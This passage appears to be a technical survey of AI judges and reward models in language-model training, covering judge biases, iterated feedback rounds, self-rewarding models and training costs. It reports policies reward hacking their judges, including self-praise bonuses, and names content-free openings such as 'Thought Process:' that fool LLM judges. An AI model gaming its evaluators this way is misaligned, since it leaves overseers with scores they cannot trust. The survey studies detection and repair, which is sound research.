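Scores also matched human preferences more often than direct choices did, for all ten judges that He and colleagues tested. With Llama-3.1-405B, agreement on summaries was 79.3% for scores and 72.8% for choices. Some of this gap may arise because they averaged the agreement for choices over both orders of each pair, so a judge that always picked the first answer would get 50%. Averaging the judge's probabilities over both orders before choosing, as Guo and colleagues did, removes much of that disadvantage.

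### What live judging gains and risks

A live AI judge grades the policy's latest answers directly, so there is no reward model to go out of date. Developers can also change what they reward by editing the judge's prompt. When Guo and colleagues told their judge to prefer shorter answers, the policy's average answer length fell from about 120 tokens to 40, and its answers were still better than the starting model's. In Constitutional AI, changing the principles requires relabelling the pairs and retraining the preference model, but no new human labels for harmfulness.

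A judge with a fixed prompt can make the same mistake at every training step. Suppose the judge in direct RLAIF scores flattering answers half a point too high on its ten-point scale. After rescaling, these answers get an extra reward of 0.11. With $\beta=0.1$ in the RLHF objective, the optimal policy triples the odds of flattery. If 10% of answers flattered the user at first, 25% would afterwards.

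Lee and colleagues warn that training can amplify a judge's biases in this way, and they recommend trained human experts as the standard for medicine and law. Liu and colleagues add that overconfidence and unfamiliar answers can also lead an AI judge to distort the goal of training. One remedy is to update the judge between rounds with expert feedback, as Ye and Benton do.

### How reliable AI judges are

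AI judges tend to accept too much. In one study that Gupta and Joshi survey, Cai and colleagues found that a language model accepted 33.6% of wrong answers on MATH-500 and rejected 16.2% of correct ones. A rule-based checker accepted no wrong answers and rejected 10.4% of correct ones. Youden's index is therefore about 0.50 for the model and 0.90 for the checker.

Some judges accept answers with no content. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested single symbols and openings such as "Thought Process:" with nothing after them. According to Gupta and Joshi, these fooled Llama-3-70B 80.6% of the time on average, Qwen2.5-72B 66.8%, GPT-4o 14.6% and o1 6.0%. In one live training run, 94% of the policy's outputs became "Thought Process:". The runs described earlier that collapsed into empty answers come from *AdvJudge-Zero* (Li, Wu and Liu, 2025), where such answers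 made up 88% of the judge's false positives.

Other biases are harder to see because the answers do have content. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) lists preferences for long answers, agreement with the user, and statements that the answer is good. He and colleagues' results suggest that the training method affects how much a policy exploits a judge's preference for length. With the same live judge, online DPO produced helpful answers nearly twice as long as those from Direct Advantage Regression.

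Adding judges helps less than their number suggests, because they tend to make the same mistakes. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026), as reported by Gupta and Joshi, a panel of nine leading models carried about as much information as two independent judges. A standard formula shows how this can happen. If the errors of any two judges have correlation $\rho$, then $n$ judges are worth

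$$n_{\mathrm{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. Nine are worth two when $\rho$ is about 0.44, and at that correlation even an unlimited number would be worth only 2.3. Smarter ways of combining the votes closed at most 11% of the gap between Kohli's panel and nine independent judges. *CARE* (Zhao, Shin and colleagues, 2026) had more success with a method that models the judges' shared errors, and beat majority voting on most benchmarks.

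A judge's accuracy can also fall as the policy improves. The judge mentioned earlier, from *Variation in Verification* (Zhou and colleagues, 2026), caught far fewer wrong answers from strong models than from weak ones. It also rejected 49.0% of correct answers to the hardest quarter of problems, compared with 0.6% for the easiest quarter. Zhou and colleagues measured this outside training, on a judge without reference answers, so Gupta and Joshi treat a similar decline in judges with references as a hypothesis.

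Accuracy is a rough guide to whether a judge is good enough to train on. In *VerifyBench* (Yan and colleagues, 2026), judges with an accuracy of 81% or less left a policy worse than it started, while those with 92% or more improved it. But a more accurate judge doesn't always train a better policy. Viswanathan and colleagues (2025) had a judge score answers against a checklist, and it trained better policies than specialised reward models that were more accurate on RewardBench.

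### How policies exploit rubric judges

Developers often give a judge a rubric, a list of criteria for each prompt, when no program can check the answer. It is hard to tell whether a policy is exploiting such a judge, because nobody knows the true quality of the answers or all of the judge's biases. Wang and colleagues avoided this problem by adding a known bias:

$$J_{\mathrm{biased}}=J_{\mathrm{unbiased}}+\alpha\,b$$

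$J_{\mathrm{unbiased}}$ is an ordinary judge's rubric score. A second judge sets $b$ to 1 if the answer has a chosen feature and to 0 otherwise. The size of the bonus is $\alpha$, which is 0.5 in the main experiments. The policy trains on the biased score, and the ordinary score is the measure of quality.

They trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO on two datasets, VerInstruct for following instructions and HealthBench for medical questions. Each run gave a bonus for one of four features: certain words, a particular format, phrases of blessing, or praise of the answer itself. They marked the start of exploitation as the step when the bonus had clearly raised scores and the feature had become common among high-scoring answers.

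Six of the eight runs ended in exploitation. The exceptions were the runs for blessings on VerInstruct and format on HealthBench, probably because the policy rarely produced those features.

| Dataset | Rewarded feature | Odds ratio | Exploitation began at step | Detector's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VerInstruct | Certain words | 1.09 | 116 | 132 |
| VerInstruct | Format | 0.86 | 301 | 383 |
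| VerInstruct | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 | 482 |
| HealthBench | Blessings | 1.02 | 68 | 75 |
| HealthBench | Certain words | 0.91 | 91 | 86 |
| HealthBench | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 | 454 |

The odds ratio shows whether a feature occurred more often in good answers (above 1) or in bad ones (below 1) during the first 60 steps. On both datasets, exploitation began later when the ratio was lower. This is likely because training on the rubric also reinforces whatever tends to accompany good answers. There are only six data points, but the pattern also held with bonuses of 0.3 and 1.0.

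The format spread more slowly than the other features once the policy had found it. When asked for the format, Qwen3-4B produced it only 66% of the time, compared with at least 95% for the other features. A bias that is safe with one policy can therefore be unsafe with a more capable one.

Self-praise did the most damage. On HealthBench, ordinary training raised the score from 42.8 to 47.4, while training with the self-praise bonus lowered it to 36.1. On IFBench, an instruction-following test, the score of the self-praising policy from VerInstruct fell from 31.7 to 23.7. But that policy did slightly better than the starting model on Arena-Hard, where an AI judge compares answers, so Arena-Hard alone would not have revealed the problem.

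Wang and colleagues also built an AI agent to find exploitation in training logs. It receives the prompts, answers, total scores and rubrics, but not the separate bonus. It compares early answers with late ones, proposes a feature that may have spread, counts how often it appears, and narrows down when the change began. The better of two versions estimated the start to within 16 steps in five of the six runs. It was off by 82 steps in the sixth, the format run, where the change was gradual. Monitors that read each step separately missed exploitation in three runs. The test included only runs with exploitation, so it doesn't show how often the agent would raise a false alarm.

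Rubrics can also fail when the judge applies them correctly. In Mahmoud and colleagues' experiments, a stronger live judge kept undeserved credit from growing. Yet Gupta and Joshi report that judges comparing answers without the rubric preferred the original model's answer on 78.4% of prompts. The policy had learned to satisfy criteria that left out much of what makes an answer good.

### Which repairs researchers have tested live

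A repair that does well on a fixed benchmark may still fail during training, when the policy keeps searching for the judge's mistakes. The table separates repairs that researchers have used during training from those they have tested only on fixed sets of answers.

| Repair | Tested in live training? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tune the judge on text that fools it (*AdvJudge-Zero*) | Yes | Average false positives per run fell from 655 to 42, and none of the eight collapses recurred |
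| Use a stronger rubric judge (Mahmoud and colleagues) | Yes | Undeserved credit stopped growing, but faults in the rubric remained |
| Score answers against a checklist (Viswanathan and colleagues) | Yes | Better policies than with specialised reward models |
| Train the judge to reject answers cut off early (Zhao and colleagues) | No | Empty openings fooled the judge only 0.1% of the time |
| Model the errors that judges share (*CARE*) | No | Better than majority voting on most benchmarks |

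Live training with judges that reason before giving a verdict has had mixed results. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), as summarised by Gupta and Joshi, found that policies exploited non-reasoning judges of every size. Policies trained with reasoning judges scored well even with the gold-standard judge, but partly by learning to write answers that fooled it too. One of these policies reached an 89.6% win rate on a creative writing benchmark.

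Even the most successful repair in the table was incomplete. *AdvJudge-Zero* reports that a new search against the repaired judges found text that worked 8.75% to 31% of the time. A developer who patches a live judge therefore needs to repeat the search on the patched version, because the policy will be rewarded for using any text that still works.

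## Collecting feedback in rounds

Training in rounds makes checking for a live judge's mistakes routine. In each round, the policy trains against a cheap judge, which can be a reward model or a prompted AI. Before the next round, a more trusted source, usually a person, judges the policy's newest answers, and the developer uses those judgments to update the cheap judge.

### The loop and its early form

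The loop needs a policy, a stand-in and a store of past verdicts, which may be empty at first.

1. The current policy writes answers to a sample of prompts.
2. The trusted source judges them, and the verdicts go into the store.
3. The developer updates the stand-in on the store, or trains a new one.
4. The policy trains online against the stand-in.
5. Training stops after a set number of steps, or when the trusted source judges a small sample and finds that quality has begun to fall.
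6. The next round starts at step 1.

The trusted source judges only the samples in steps 2 and 5, no matter how many answers the policy generates in step 4. But semi-online DPO needs a judgment on every answer.

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic, 2022) describes an early form of this loop. Crowdworkers talked with language models, mostly 52-billion-parameter ones, and chose between two answers at each turn. About once a week, the researchers trained new reward models and policies, then gave the new policies to the crowdworkers. Meta later trained Llama 3 in rounds too.

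Bai and colleagues used the weekly refresh because reward models became unreliable at high scores. They showed this by splitting their comparisons in half and training a reward model on each half. They then trained a policy against the first model and scored its answers with both. The two models agreed until the policy had trained on about 150,000 samples, after which the first gave higher scores than the second. The researchers attributed this to a lack of very good answers in the data. A policy trained to score highly writes such answers, so sending them to the crowdworkers fills the gap.

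In each round, the researchers mixed the new comparisons with the old ones and trained both models from scratch. Reinforcement learning tends to make a policy's answers less varied, which would narrow the new data, so the researchers gave the crowdworkers several versions of the policy at once. Judging also became harder as the answers improved. The final reward model agreed with the crowdworkers on 74% of pairs from the early models, but on only 67% of pairs from the policies trained in rounds.

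A controlled experiment tested whether fresh data helps when the amount of data stays the same. The first policy's reward model learned from about 44,000 comparisons of the early models' answers. The second policy's reward model learned from about 15,000 of these, 15,000 comparisons of answers that an earlier reward model had picked as the best of several, and 15,000 comparisons of answers from the policies trained in rounds. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the second policy. The experiment doesn't show how much of the gain came from each of the two newer kinds of data.

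More rounds of feedback can't supply information that raters aren't asked for. For harmlessness data, Bai and colleagues had crowdworkers provoke the model and pick the more harmful of two answers. The comparisons showed what to avoid, but not what a good reply to a harmful request looks like. Some early policies recommended therapy whenever a user expressed any displeasure. The researchers reduced the problem by training on a larger share of helpfulness prompts, and suggested asking raters for the best answer in future.

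### What to carry over from one round to the next

A developer has to decide which data, reward model and policy to carry into the next round. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, compared the options in a simulation where a gold model with 7 billion parameters replaced human raters. The policy had 410 million parameters and the reward models had 70 or 160 million. In each of four rounds, the gold model compared pairs of the latest policy's answers to 1,000 instructions, and the policy then trained for 6,000 steps with PPO and a very weak KL penalty. They ran nearly every method with eight random seeds.

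| Choice | Options tested | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Preference data | Latest round only; a fixed-size sample from all rounds; all rounds pooled | Pooling gave the highest true quality |
| Reward model | Latest one; average or minimum of all rounds' scores; average of their parameters | Little difference with small reward models; with larger ones, combining scores came close to pooling the data |
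| Starting policy | Latest policy; a blend of old and new parameters; the original fine-tuned model | Starting again from the original was the most reliable |

In the first round, the gold score, which measures true quality, collapsed once the policy had moved far from its starting point, falling below zero at a KL divergence of about 200. By the fourth round, every way of combining the data prevented this collapse, as long as the policy started again from the original model.

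Continuing from the latest policy was risky because overoptimisation carried over into later rounds. A policy that had overoptimised in the first two rounds never recovered, and its average gold score stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth. Prolonged training had also made its answers less varied, which left little to reinforce. The blended policies improved steadily, but they started the later rounds far from the original model and didn't catch up with policies that restarted from it. Blending also didn't correct the runs with the worst overoptimisation.

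The gains faded after three rounds, and some overoptimisation remained after four with every method. Wolf and colleagues also compared the distribution of the reward model's scores with the gold model's. The two distributions drifted apart again late in every round, even when the averages looked close. A developer who tracks only the average score could miss this.

Part of the benefit of pooling probably comes from having more data. By the fourth round, the pooled set had 4,000 comparisons, while the alternatives had 1,000. Wolf and colleagues point to Gao and colleagues' finding that more data reduces overoptimisation. Comparing the pooled method's first and fourth rounds has the same weakness, because the amount of data also grew between them. The controlled experiment by Bai and colleagues is therefore better evidence that fresh answers help in themselves.

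Developers can also adapt a reward model to the new policy without any new verdicts. In *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann and Ishida (2025) repeatedly retrain the reward model on the old comparisons, giving more weight to answers that the current policy is more likely to write. Their method made the reward model more accurate and led to better policies than standard RLHF on summarisation and chatbot data. Like Nguyen and colleagues' weighting for DPO, it can't add a verdict on a kind of answer that nobody has judged.

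### Shorter rounds

*Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) compared rounds of different lengths on a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model. A reward model based on the much larger Gemini 1.5 Pro simulated the human raters. The offline version collected every comparison on the starting model's answers. The periodic version refreshed its data every 25,600 comparisons and retrained its reward model and policy from scratch. The online version updated both after every 64 comparisons, without restarting.

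The periodic and online versions both needed far fewer comparisons than the offline one. According to Asghari and colleagues, shorter periods bring larger gains, but retraining from scratch each time soon takes too much computation. Small updates avoid this problem and also let the policy continue from its latest version, probably because the reward model never had time to fall far behind. Continuing from the latest version had failed in Wolf and colleagues' simulation.

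The small updates worked only after a small positive constant was added to every answer's training signal. The original signal was the reward model's probability that the answer would beat a rival answer, minus one half. Without the constant, performance collapsed partway through training. Adding it prevented the collapse better than lowering the learning rate or going back to an earlier version of the policy.

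The best version also chose which answers to ask about. It wrote 16 answers to each prompt, had 100 small networks predict which answer in every pair would win, and sent raters the pair on which the predictions varied most. With fewer than 20,000 comparisons, it did as well as the offline version did with 200,000. The paper's larger claim of a thousandfold saving at a million comparisons is an extrapolation.

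### Written feedback from an expert

Ye and Benton apply the loop to work that few people can judge well. In one setting, Qwen3-8B wrote short stories of about 1,000 words, and Claude Opus 4.1 served as the expert. In the other, Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote plans for the first experiment on an AI alignment research proposal, and Claude Opus 4.5 served as the expert. Both experts wrote a detailed critique before giving a score out of 100. The stand-in was the untrained policy model, prompted to grade answers.

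They measure success as the share of a performance gap that a method recovers:

$$\text{gap recovered}=\frac{R_{\text{method}}-R_{\text{start}}}{R_{\text{direct}}-R_{\text{start}}}$$

The three $R$ values are the expert's average scores for a policy's answers after training with the method, before any training, and after training directly on the expert's scores. Direct training raised the average by 39 points for stories and 18 for research plans, so recovering 35% of the gap means gaining about 14 points for stories or 6 for research plans.

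Training against the unmodified stand-in soon led to overoptimisation. Even when Ye and Benton used the expert to choose the best stopping point, this training recovered only 8% of the gap for Qwen and 39% for Haiku. They then tried two ways of updating the stand-in.

The first was to change the stand-in's prompt. A strong model read ten answers, with the expert's and the stand-in's grades for each, and wrote a rubric to bring the stand-in's grades closer to the expert's. The researchers generated several such rubrics, kept the three whose scores best matched the expert's grades on a separate set of answers, and averaged those scores during training. After every 50 steps, the expert graded 100 new answers. If the expert's average grade had fallen by at least one standard deviation, the researchers stopped training and gave the stand-in a new prompt.

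This recovered up to 35% of the gap for Qwen with about 3,000 expert verdicts, 50 times fewer than direct training. Most of those verdicts were used to choose between rubrics and check for overoptimisation, not to write the rubrics. For Haiku, rubrics recovered about 35% with 30 times fewer verdicts, but this was no better than the unmodified stand-in. With both models, nearly all the improvement came before the second round. Once the policy had trained against the stand-in, new instructions did little to correct the stand-in's judgement.

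The second way was to fine-tune the stand-in to reproduce the expert's full critiques and scores. Ye and Benton first collected a large batch of verdicts on the starting model's answers, then collected smaller batches on the latest policy's answers at fixed intervals.

| Policy | First batch of verdicts | Each later batch | Training steps between batches | Gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 20,000 | 10,000 | 800 | 100% |
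| Qwen3-8B | 9,000 | 4,500 | 500 | About 80% |
| Qwen3-8B | 3,000 | 1,500 | 500 | About 80% |
| Haiku 4.5 | 6,000 | 3,000 | 250 | 100% |
| Haiku 4.5 | 3,000 | 1,500 | 250 | 100% |

Fine-tuning closed the whole gap for Haiku with a tenth as many expert verdicts as direct training. For Qwen, it took a third as many verdicts to close the whole gap, and as few as a twentieth to close about 80% of it. The first batch had to be large because fine-tuning on a small number of critiques made Qwen's grades agree less with the expert's.

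The written critiques were essential. Ye and Benton also trained a stand-in for Qwen on the same number of verdicts as in the first row of the table, but used only the scores. In every round, the policy exploited this stand-in within 200 steps. Each new batch of verdicts restored the stand-in's agreement with the expert, but the policy quickly found new mistakes to exploit. Most reward models in RLHF also learn from scores alone, so they may need refreshing far more often than stand-ins that learn from explanations.

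The expert's scores, however, were not needed. In one variant, the stand-in graded answers with the expert's critique in its prompt, and the researchers then trained it to give the same grades without the critique. It recovered about 80% of the gap whether or not the prompt had also included the expert's score, with as little data as in the third row. Human experts could therefore write comments without having to score consistently on a 100-point scale.

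Another test separated the effect of a better stand-in from that of longer training. Ye and Benton trained the original Qwen model again, using the fine-tuned stand-in from each round. The stand-ins from the second and third rounds led to full recovery, but the one from the first round did not. All of them agreed with the expert about equally well on answers from near the start of training, so an audit on the starting model's answers would have missed the difference. The later stand-ins stayed accurate for longer because they had learned from answers written by a trained policy.

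These results come from one or two runs per method, two tasks, and an AI model in place of a human expert. The same AI expert measured the final quality, so we can't tell from these experiments whether the policies learned to exploit it. Training directly on the expert's scores did eventually make the policies' answers collapse into a narrow range, and the researchers stopped that training by hand.

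### Testing whether a stand-in is still usable

Checking the expert's average score reveals overoptimisation only after it has started, and Ye and Benton found the damage hard to reverse. So they looked for a way to judge a stand-in before training on it.

Their test starts from a simple model of one training step, in which an answer's probability changes in proportion to its advantage under the stand-in, $A_{\mathrm{st}}$. The expected change in the expert's average score is then

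$$\Delta J_{\mathrm{exp}}\approx\eta\,\mathbb{E}_{x,\,y}\big[R_{\mathrm{exp}}(x,y)\,A_{\mathrm{st}}(x,y)\big]$$

where $R_{\mathrm{exp}}$ is the expert's score and $\eta$ is the size of the step. Training should help if the stand-in gives higher advantages to the answers that the expert scores higher. The test measures this as a correlation, computed separately for each prompt and then averaged:

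$$\rho=\mathbb{E}_x\left[\frac{\mathbb{E}_y[A_{\mathrm{exp}}A_{\mathrm{st}}\mid x]}{\sigma[A_{\mathrm{exp}}\mid x]\;\sigma[A_{\mathrm{st}}\mid x]}\right]$$

Here $A_{\mathrm{exp}}$ is the answer's advantage under the expert, and $\sigma$ is a standard deviation over answers to the same prompt. Suppose the stand-in scores four stories on one topic 80, 70, 60 and 50, and the expert scores them 75, 60, 65 and 40. The correlation is 0.88, even though they rank the middle two stories in opposite order. If the expert's scores were instead 45, 60, 65 and 70, the correlation would be −0.96, and training would favour the story the expert scored lowest.

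Computing the correlation within each prompt matters because GRPO only compares answers to the same prompt. A stand-in that gave higher scores to topics that lead to good stories, but couldn't distinguish between two stories on the same topic, would correlate well with the expert overall and be useless for training. For a checker that only accepts or rejects, the correlation with correctness is positive exactly when Youden's index is positive, so the test extends Rad and colleagues' condition to graded scores.

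A clean estimate takes roughly 1,000 expert verdicts; Ye and Benton used 16 answers to each of 50 or 60 prompts. Because it needs so many verdicts, the test is most useful for choosing between stand-ins made in the same way, where the one with the higher correlation usually trained a better policy. It can also show that a stand-in is becoming less reliable, since the correlation fell during training and fell faster when the stand-in was easier to exploit.

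A positive correlation doesn't guarantee that training will help. In some later rounds, the expert's scores fell although the correlation was still positive. A related estimate based on the actual parameter updates nearly always predicted improvement, even while quality was declining. Ye and Benton suggest that the approximation misses sudden failures, such as incoherent or extremely long answers, which can lower quality more in a few steps than many small improvements raise it.

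The split-data experiment by Bai and colleagues provides a warning sign that requires no new feedback. A developer can train against one reward model, hold out the other, and watch for the point where the held-out model's scores stop rising with the first model's. This method can't reveal mistakes that both models learned from the same raters.

### When the policy is its own judge

Self-rewarding training also collects feedback in rounds, but the feedback comes from the model being trained instead of a trusted source. In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) first fine-tuned Llama 2 70B on 3,200 human-written answers and 1,630 examples of grading. The model then wrote four answers to each new prompt and graded each answer three times on a five-point scale. They paired the answers with the highest and lowest average grades for DPO. The resulting model wrote and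 graded the answers for the next round, so the judge changed along with the policy.

| | First model | Second model | Third model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win rate on AlpacaEval | 9.9% | 15.4% | 20.4% |
| Agreement with human rankings of answer pairs | 78.7% | 80.4% | 81.7% |
| Average answer length (characters) | 1,092 | 1,552 | 2,552 |

The model became a slightly better judge without any new grading examples, which Yuan and colleagues attribute to its getting better at following instructions in general. In a small blind comparison, the researchers themselves also preferred the later models. But the answers more than doubled in length, and mathematics and logical reasoning did not improve. The researchers expected the gains to level off, and left open whether the model could exploit its own grading.

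In a follow-up study, *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards* (2024), win rates fell in the third round, both for a method that took its rewards from the policy's own probabilities and for one that used an AI judge. Another follow-up, *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024), points out that the original method never trains the model's judging directly. The paper's own method also has the model grade its judgements and trains it on the better ones, but needs an extra rule to stop answers from growing longer.

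The comparisons also become less informative. In *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) found that the quality gap between preferred and rejected answers shrank ninefold over the rounds. As both kinds of answer improve and grow more alike, their DPO updates nearly cancel. To fix this, the researchers take rejected answers from the initial model where those are worse, and look for better preferred answers in a temporary, further-trained version of the policy. With Llama-3.1-8B and similar computation, this method reached 29.4% on AlpacaEval, against 19.7% for ordinary self-rewarding.

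A theoretical treatment shows what a policy can learn from itself. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) models the self-given reward as the logarithm of the probability that the policy already gives an answer. If each round solved the RLHF objective exactly, with the latest policy as the reference model, the new policy would be

$$\pi_{t+1}(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_t(y\mid x)^{\,1+1/\beta}$$

With $\beta=1$ and two possible answers, the probability of an answer that the policy gives 60% of the time would rise to 69%, 84% and 96% over three rounds. This helps if the more common answer is correct and harms if it is wrong. The rounds add no outside information in this simple model, though a real judge prompt can bring out knowledge that the policy's answers don't reflect.

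The clearest evidence of harm comes from *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026). Qwen3 models wrote and judged answers to school maths problems in a format that kept accuracy low by suppressing reasoning. After two rounds of DPO, the 4-billion-parameter model's judge accepted 94% of answers, up from 72%, although accuracy stayed at about 20%. This inflation disappeared when Zhou rewarded correct answers instead and kept the rest of the training the same.

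Models from the Llama and Gemma families also accepted more of the wrong answers after the policy's training than before, so the policy had not just exploited a quirk of one judge. A panel that required judges from all three families to accept an answer still passed 55% of the wrong ones.

The possible damage depends on how often the policy is wrong. With $a$ again standing for the policy's accuracy and $f_+$ and $f_-$ for the judge's error rates, the gap between the share of answers that the judge accepts and the share that is correct is

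$$(1-a)\,f_+-a\,f_-\;\le\;1-a$$

The measured gap was 74 points at an accuracy of 20%, where the largest possible gap is 80. The gap was 9 to 13 points when the models could reason and solved 76% to 88% of the problems before training. Self-judgement is therefore least reliable on hard problems, where the policy has the most to learn.

Zhou found a remedy that needs no outside answers. The judge still accepted 72% of wrong answers when told to recompute the solution, but only 1.2% when required to commit to its own answer before comparing it with the one being judged. Training with this kind of judge kept false positives at zero. The method works only when the judge can solve the problem itself, and it has no obvious counterpart for short stories or research plans, which have no single right answer.

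A little outside information can also stabilise training. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a policy that graded itself improved at first, then lost accuracy sharply while its reward kept rising. Giving the judge the correct answer for 10% of prompts, or even 1%, prevented the collapse. Egashira and colleagues needed far more outside help to counter the worst flaw they studied.

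Retraining the judge on its own output sometimes also helps. In *Towards Agentic Self-Learning LLMs in Search Environment* (2025), a policy began to exploit a frozen judge by the third cycle, and retraining the judge on either self-generated or real data substantially reduced the problem. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, warns that a judge and policy that adapt only to each other can converge on the same shortcut. Self-generated data can keep a judge up to date with the policy's new answers, but it can't reliably correct a mistake they share.

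### Does a cautious offline start backfire?

Many pipelines train the policy offline before training it live. Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *Pessimism's Paradox*, claim that keeping the policy closer to its reference model offline makes it exploit a live reward model more later. They trained Qwen3-14B with DPO at $\beta$ values of 0.31, 1.00 and 2.38, then trained each resulting policy on maths problems against three small reward models. Their measure of exploitation rose with $\beta$, from 31.1 to 43.0 to 145.8.

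Three results in a perfect order are weak evidence, since random results would come out in this order one time in six. The measurements also don't fit the proposed mechanism, in which a higher $\beta$ makes the policy's answers less varied and moves them away from the reward models' training data, making those models easier to exploit. The three policies had nearly identical entropy, a measure of variety, at 0.81 to 0.82, and the most cautious policy's entropy rose slightly during live training. Its answers were also closer to the reward models' training data than the other two policies' answers were. The paper's proof shows entropy rising with $\beta$, the reverse of what it sets out to prove.

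The penalty during live training also increased with $\beta$, so the runs differed in more than their starting points. The measure of exploitation is the difference between reward and accuracy after each is divided by its initial value. In the least cautious run, this difference fell as low as −3 million, probably because the first batch contained no correct answers and the calculation divided by almost zero. Any later correct answer would then have outweighed the rise in reward, making that run look safer than it was.

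## Cost, delay and the use of human judgement

The main reason to train in rounds is to save human verdicts, which live training uses up quickly. A run of the size Lyu and colleagues used, with 300 steps, 32 prompts per step and eight answers per prompt, needs 76,800 verdicts. One person judging an answer a minute would need 1,280 hours, or 32 working weeks. Labelling a fixed set of 10,000 pairs at one pair a minute would take about 167 hours, or just over four weeks.

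Developers seldom find the right settings on the first attempt, and the gap widens with every further run. Ten live runs need 768,000 verdicts, while ten offline runs can reuse the same 10,000 labels.

The table turns these figures into money. The wages, speeds and token price are round numbers assumed for illustration.

| Source | Assumed effort per verdict | One live run | 10,000 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
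| General rater | 1 minute at $20 an hour | $25,600 | $3,300 |
| Expert who writes comments | 10 minutes at $100 an hour | $1,280,000 | $167,000 |
| AI judge | 2,000 tokens at $1 per million | $154 | $20 |

The live run costs 7.7 times as much as the dataset for every feedback source. The difference hardly matters for an AI judge, but it makes live expert feedback too expensive for most projects. Even after the tenfold saving that Ye and Benton achieved with one of their models, live expert feedback would cost $128,000.

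### Waiting for verdicts

If ten raters share the 256 answers in each step of the run above, they need about 26 minutes per step. The run then takes more than five days even if they work around the clock, and the hardware is idle for most of that time. Hiring 256 raters would cut the wait to a minute per step for the same total wages, but only if all of them were ready whenever a step ended.

Waiting for live feedback is expensive in a large run. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a 70-billion-parameter chatbot at Meta on 256 H100 chips for one to two days, over about 10,000 steps. A one-minute pause per step would have added about a week and left the chips idle for about 43,000 chip-hours, compared with the 6,000 to 12,000 used for training.

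The other option is to keep training while waiting for the verdicts, so each verdict applies to an answer from an older policy. Meta's run made one update every 9 to 17 seconds. At that pace, a verdict that takes a minute arrives three to seven updates late, and one that takes an hour arrives 200 to 400 updates late.

### Training on slightly old answers

Even with an automatic judge, some hardware sits idle, because generating answers and updating a model run best on different software. Noukhovitch, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Asynchronous RLHF*, found that a library built for generation produced answers from a 7-billion-parameter model 12 times as fast as a popular training library. Developers can give each job its own chips, but then one group sits idle while the other works. A single long answer can also hold up a whole batch, according to Lambert's textbook.

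Asynchronous training keeps both groups busy by letting the policy learn from answers that are one step old. In Noukhovitch and colleagues' experiments, this delay did no measurable harm. An 8-billion-parameter chatbot reached the same 57.2% win rate against human-written answers in 38% less time. A 1-billion-parameter model solved 52.6% of school maths problems after 129 minutes of asynchronous training, compared with 52.2% after 218 minutes of ordinary training.

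Longer delays did reduce performance. The researchers tested this by having the policy generate up to 64 batches in advance, then training on them one after another. PPO did almost as well with two batches as with one, but got steadily worse beyond that. Online DPO was the most robust to delay and the only method that still learned a reasonable amount with 64 batches. Larger policies were less affected by training on old answers, but larger reward models made no difference.

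If slow verdicts leave the training chips idle, the chips can make two or three passes over each judged batch. With policies of 410 million and 1 billion parameters, this raised the win rate for a given number of judged answers, but it also increased the KL divergence from the starting model.

Reinforcement learning methods usually correct for old answers by giving each one a weight $w_i$, the ratio of its probability under the current policy to its probability under the policy that wrote it. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Stable Asynchrony*, found that with long delays a few answers get very large weights and dominate the update. The effective sample size shows how serious this is:

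$$\mathrm{ESS}=\frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

Eight answers with equal weights count as eight, but if one has a weight of 10 and the other seven have weights of 0.5, the eight count as only 1.8. Huang and colleagues reduce the learning rate when this effective count falls, and also change the baseline they compare rewards against. With both changes, training remained stable with answers up to 128 steps old.

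Without such a correction, GRPO fails at much shorter delays. *GAC* (2026) reports that a delay of 16 steps substantially lowered GRPO's accuracy on seven reasoning benchmarks, and that training collapsed at 32. The paper's gradient correction recovered most of the lost accuracy at 16 steps and kept training stable at 32. *LLMs Can Learn to Reason Via Off-Policy RL* (2026) reports that a method designed for old data equalled or beat GRPO on competition maths and programming while learning more from each answer.

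A delay of a few minutes therefore need not reduce quality much, if the training method suits it. At the pace of Meta's run, however, a verdict that took an hour would be older than any that Huang and colleagues tested, and people who work in shifts take longer than an hour.

### Choosing which answers people compare

A developer with a small budget for human verdicts can try to spend it on the most informative comparisons, a practice known as active selection. Asghari and colleagues used it in their online training. In one example, the prompt asked whether a comment was positive or negative, without reasons. Their selection rule ranked "Positive." and "Positive sentiment." as the least useful pair because the two answers mean the same thing. It ranked "positive" and "Neutral." as the most useful pair because the answers differ in meaning, so a human choice between them is informative.

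They estimate that earlier work achieved two- to fivefold gains on a narrower range of prompts. Part of their own tenfold saving came from frequent updates rather than selection.

*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared random and active selection of answer pairs for judging in online DPO, using four models with 1.7 to 7 billion parameters and judges that ranged from a small, weak reward model to GPT-5. The active method picked the prompts on which the policy was least certain what to write, then picked the pairs of answers to those prompts with the largest gap between the policy's implicit rewards. Active selection gave no consistent advantage in win rate, and each cycle of selecting, judging and updating took about 20 times as long as with random selection.

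Selection did make training more stable for one model, Gemma-2B. When it was trained on random pairs for harmlessness, some runs collapsed, and average accuracy on general benchmarks fell by 9.6 points with one judge and 12.4 with another. With selected pairs, accuracy changed by less than half a point. The win rate did not improve meaningfully, so selection did not reduce the number of labels needed.

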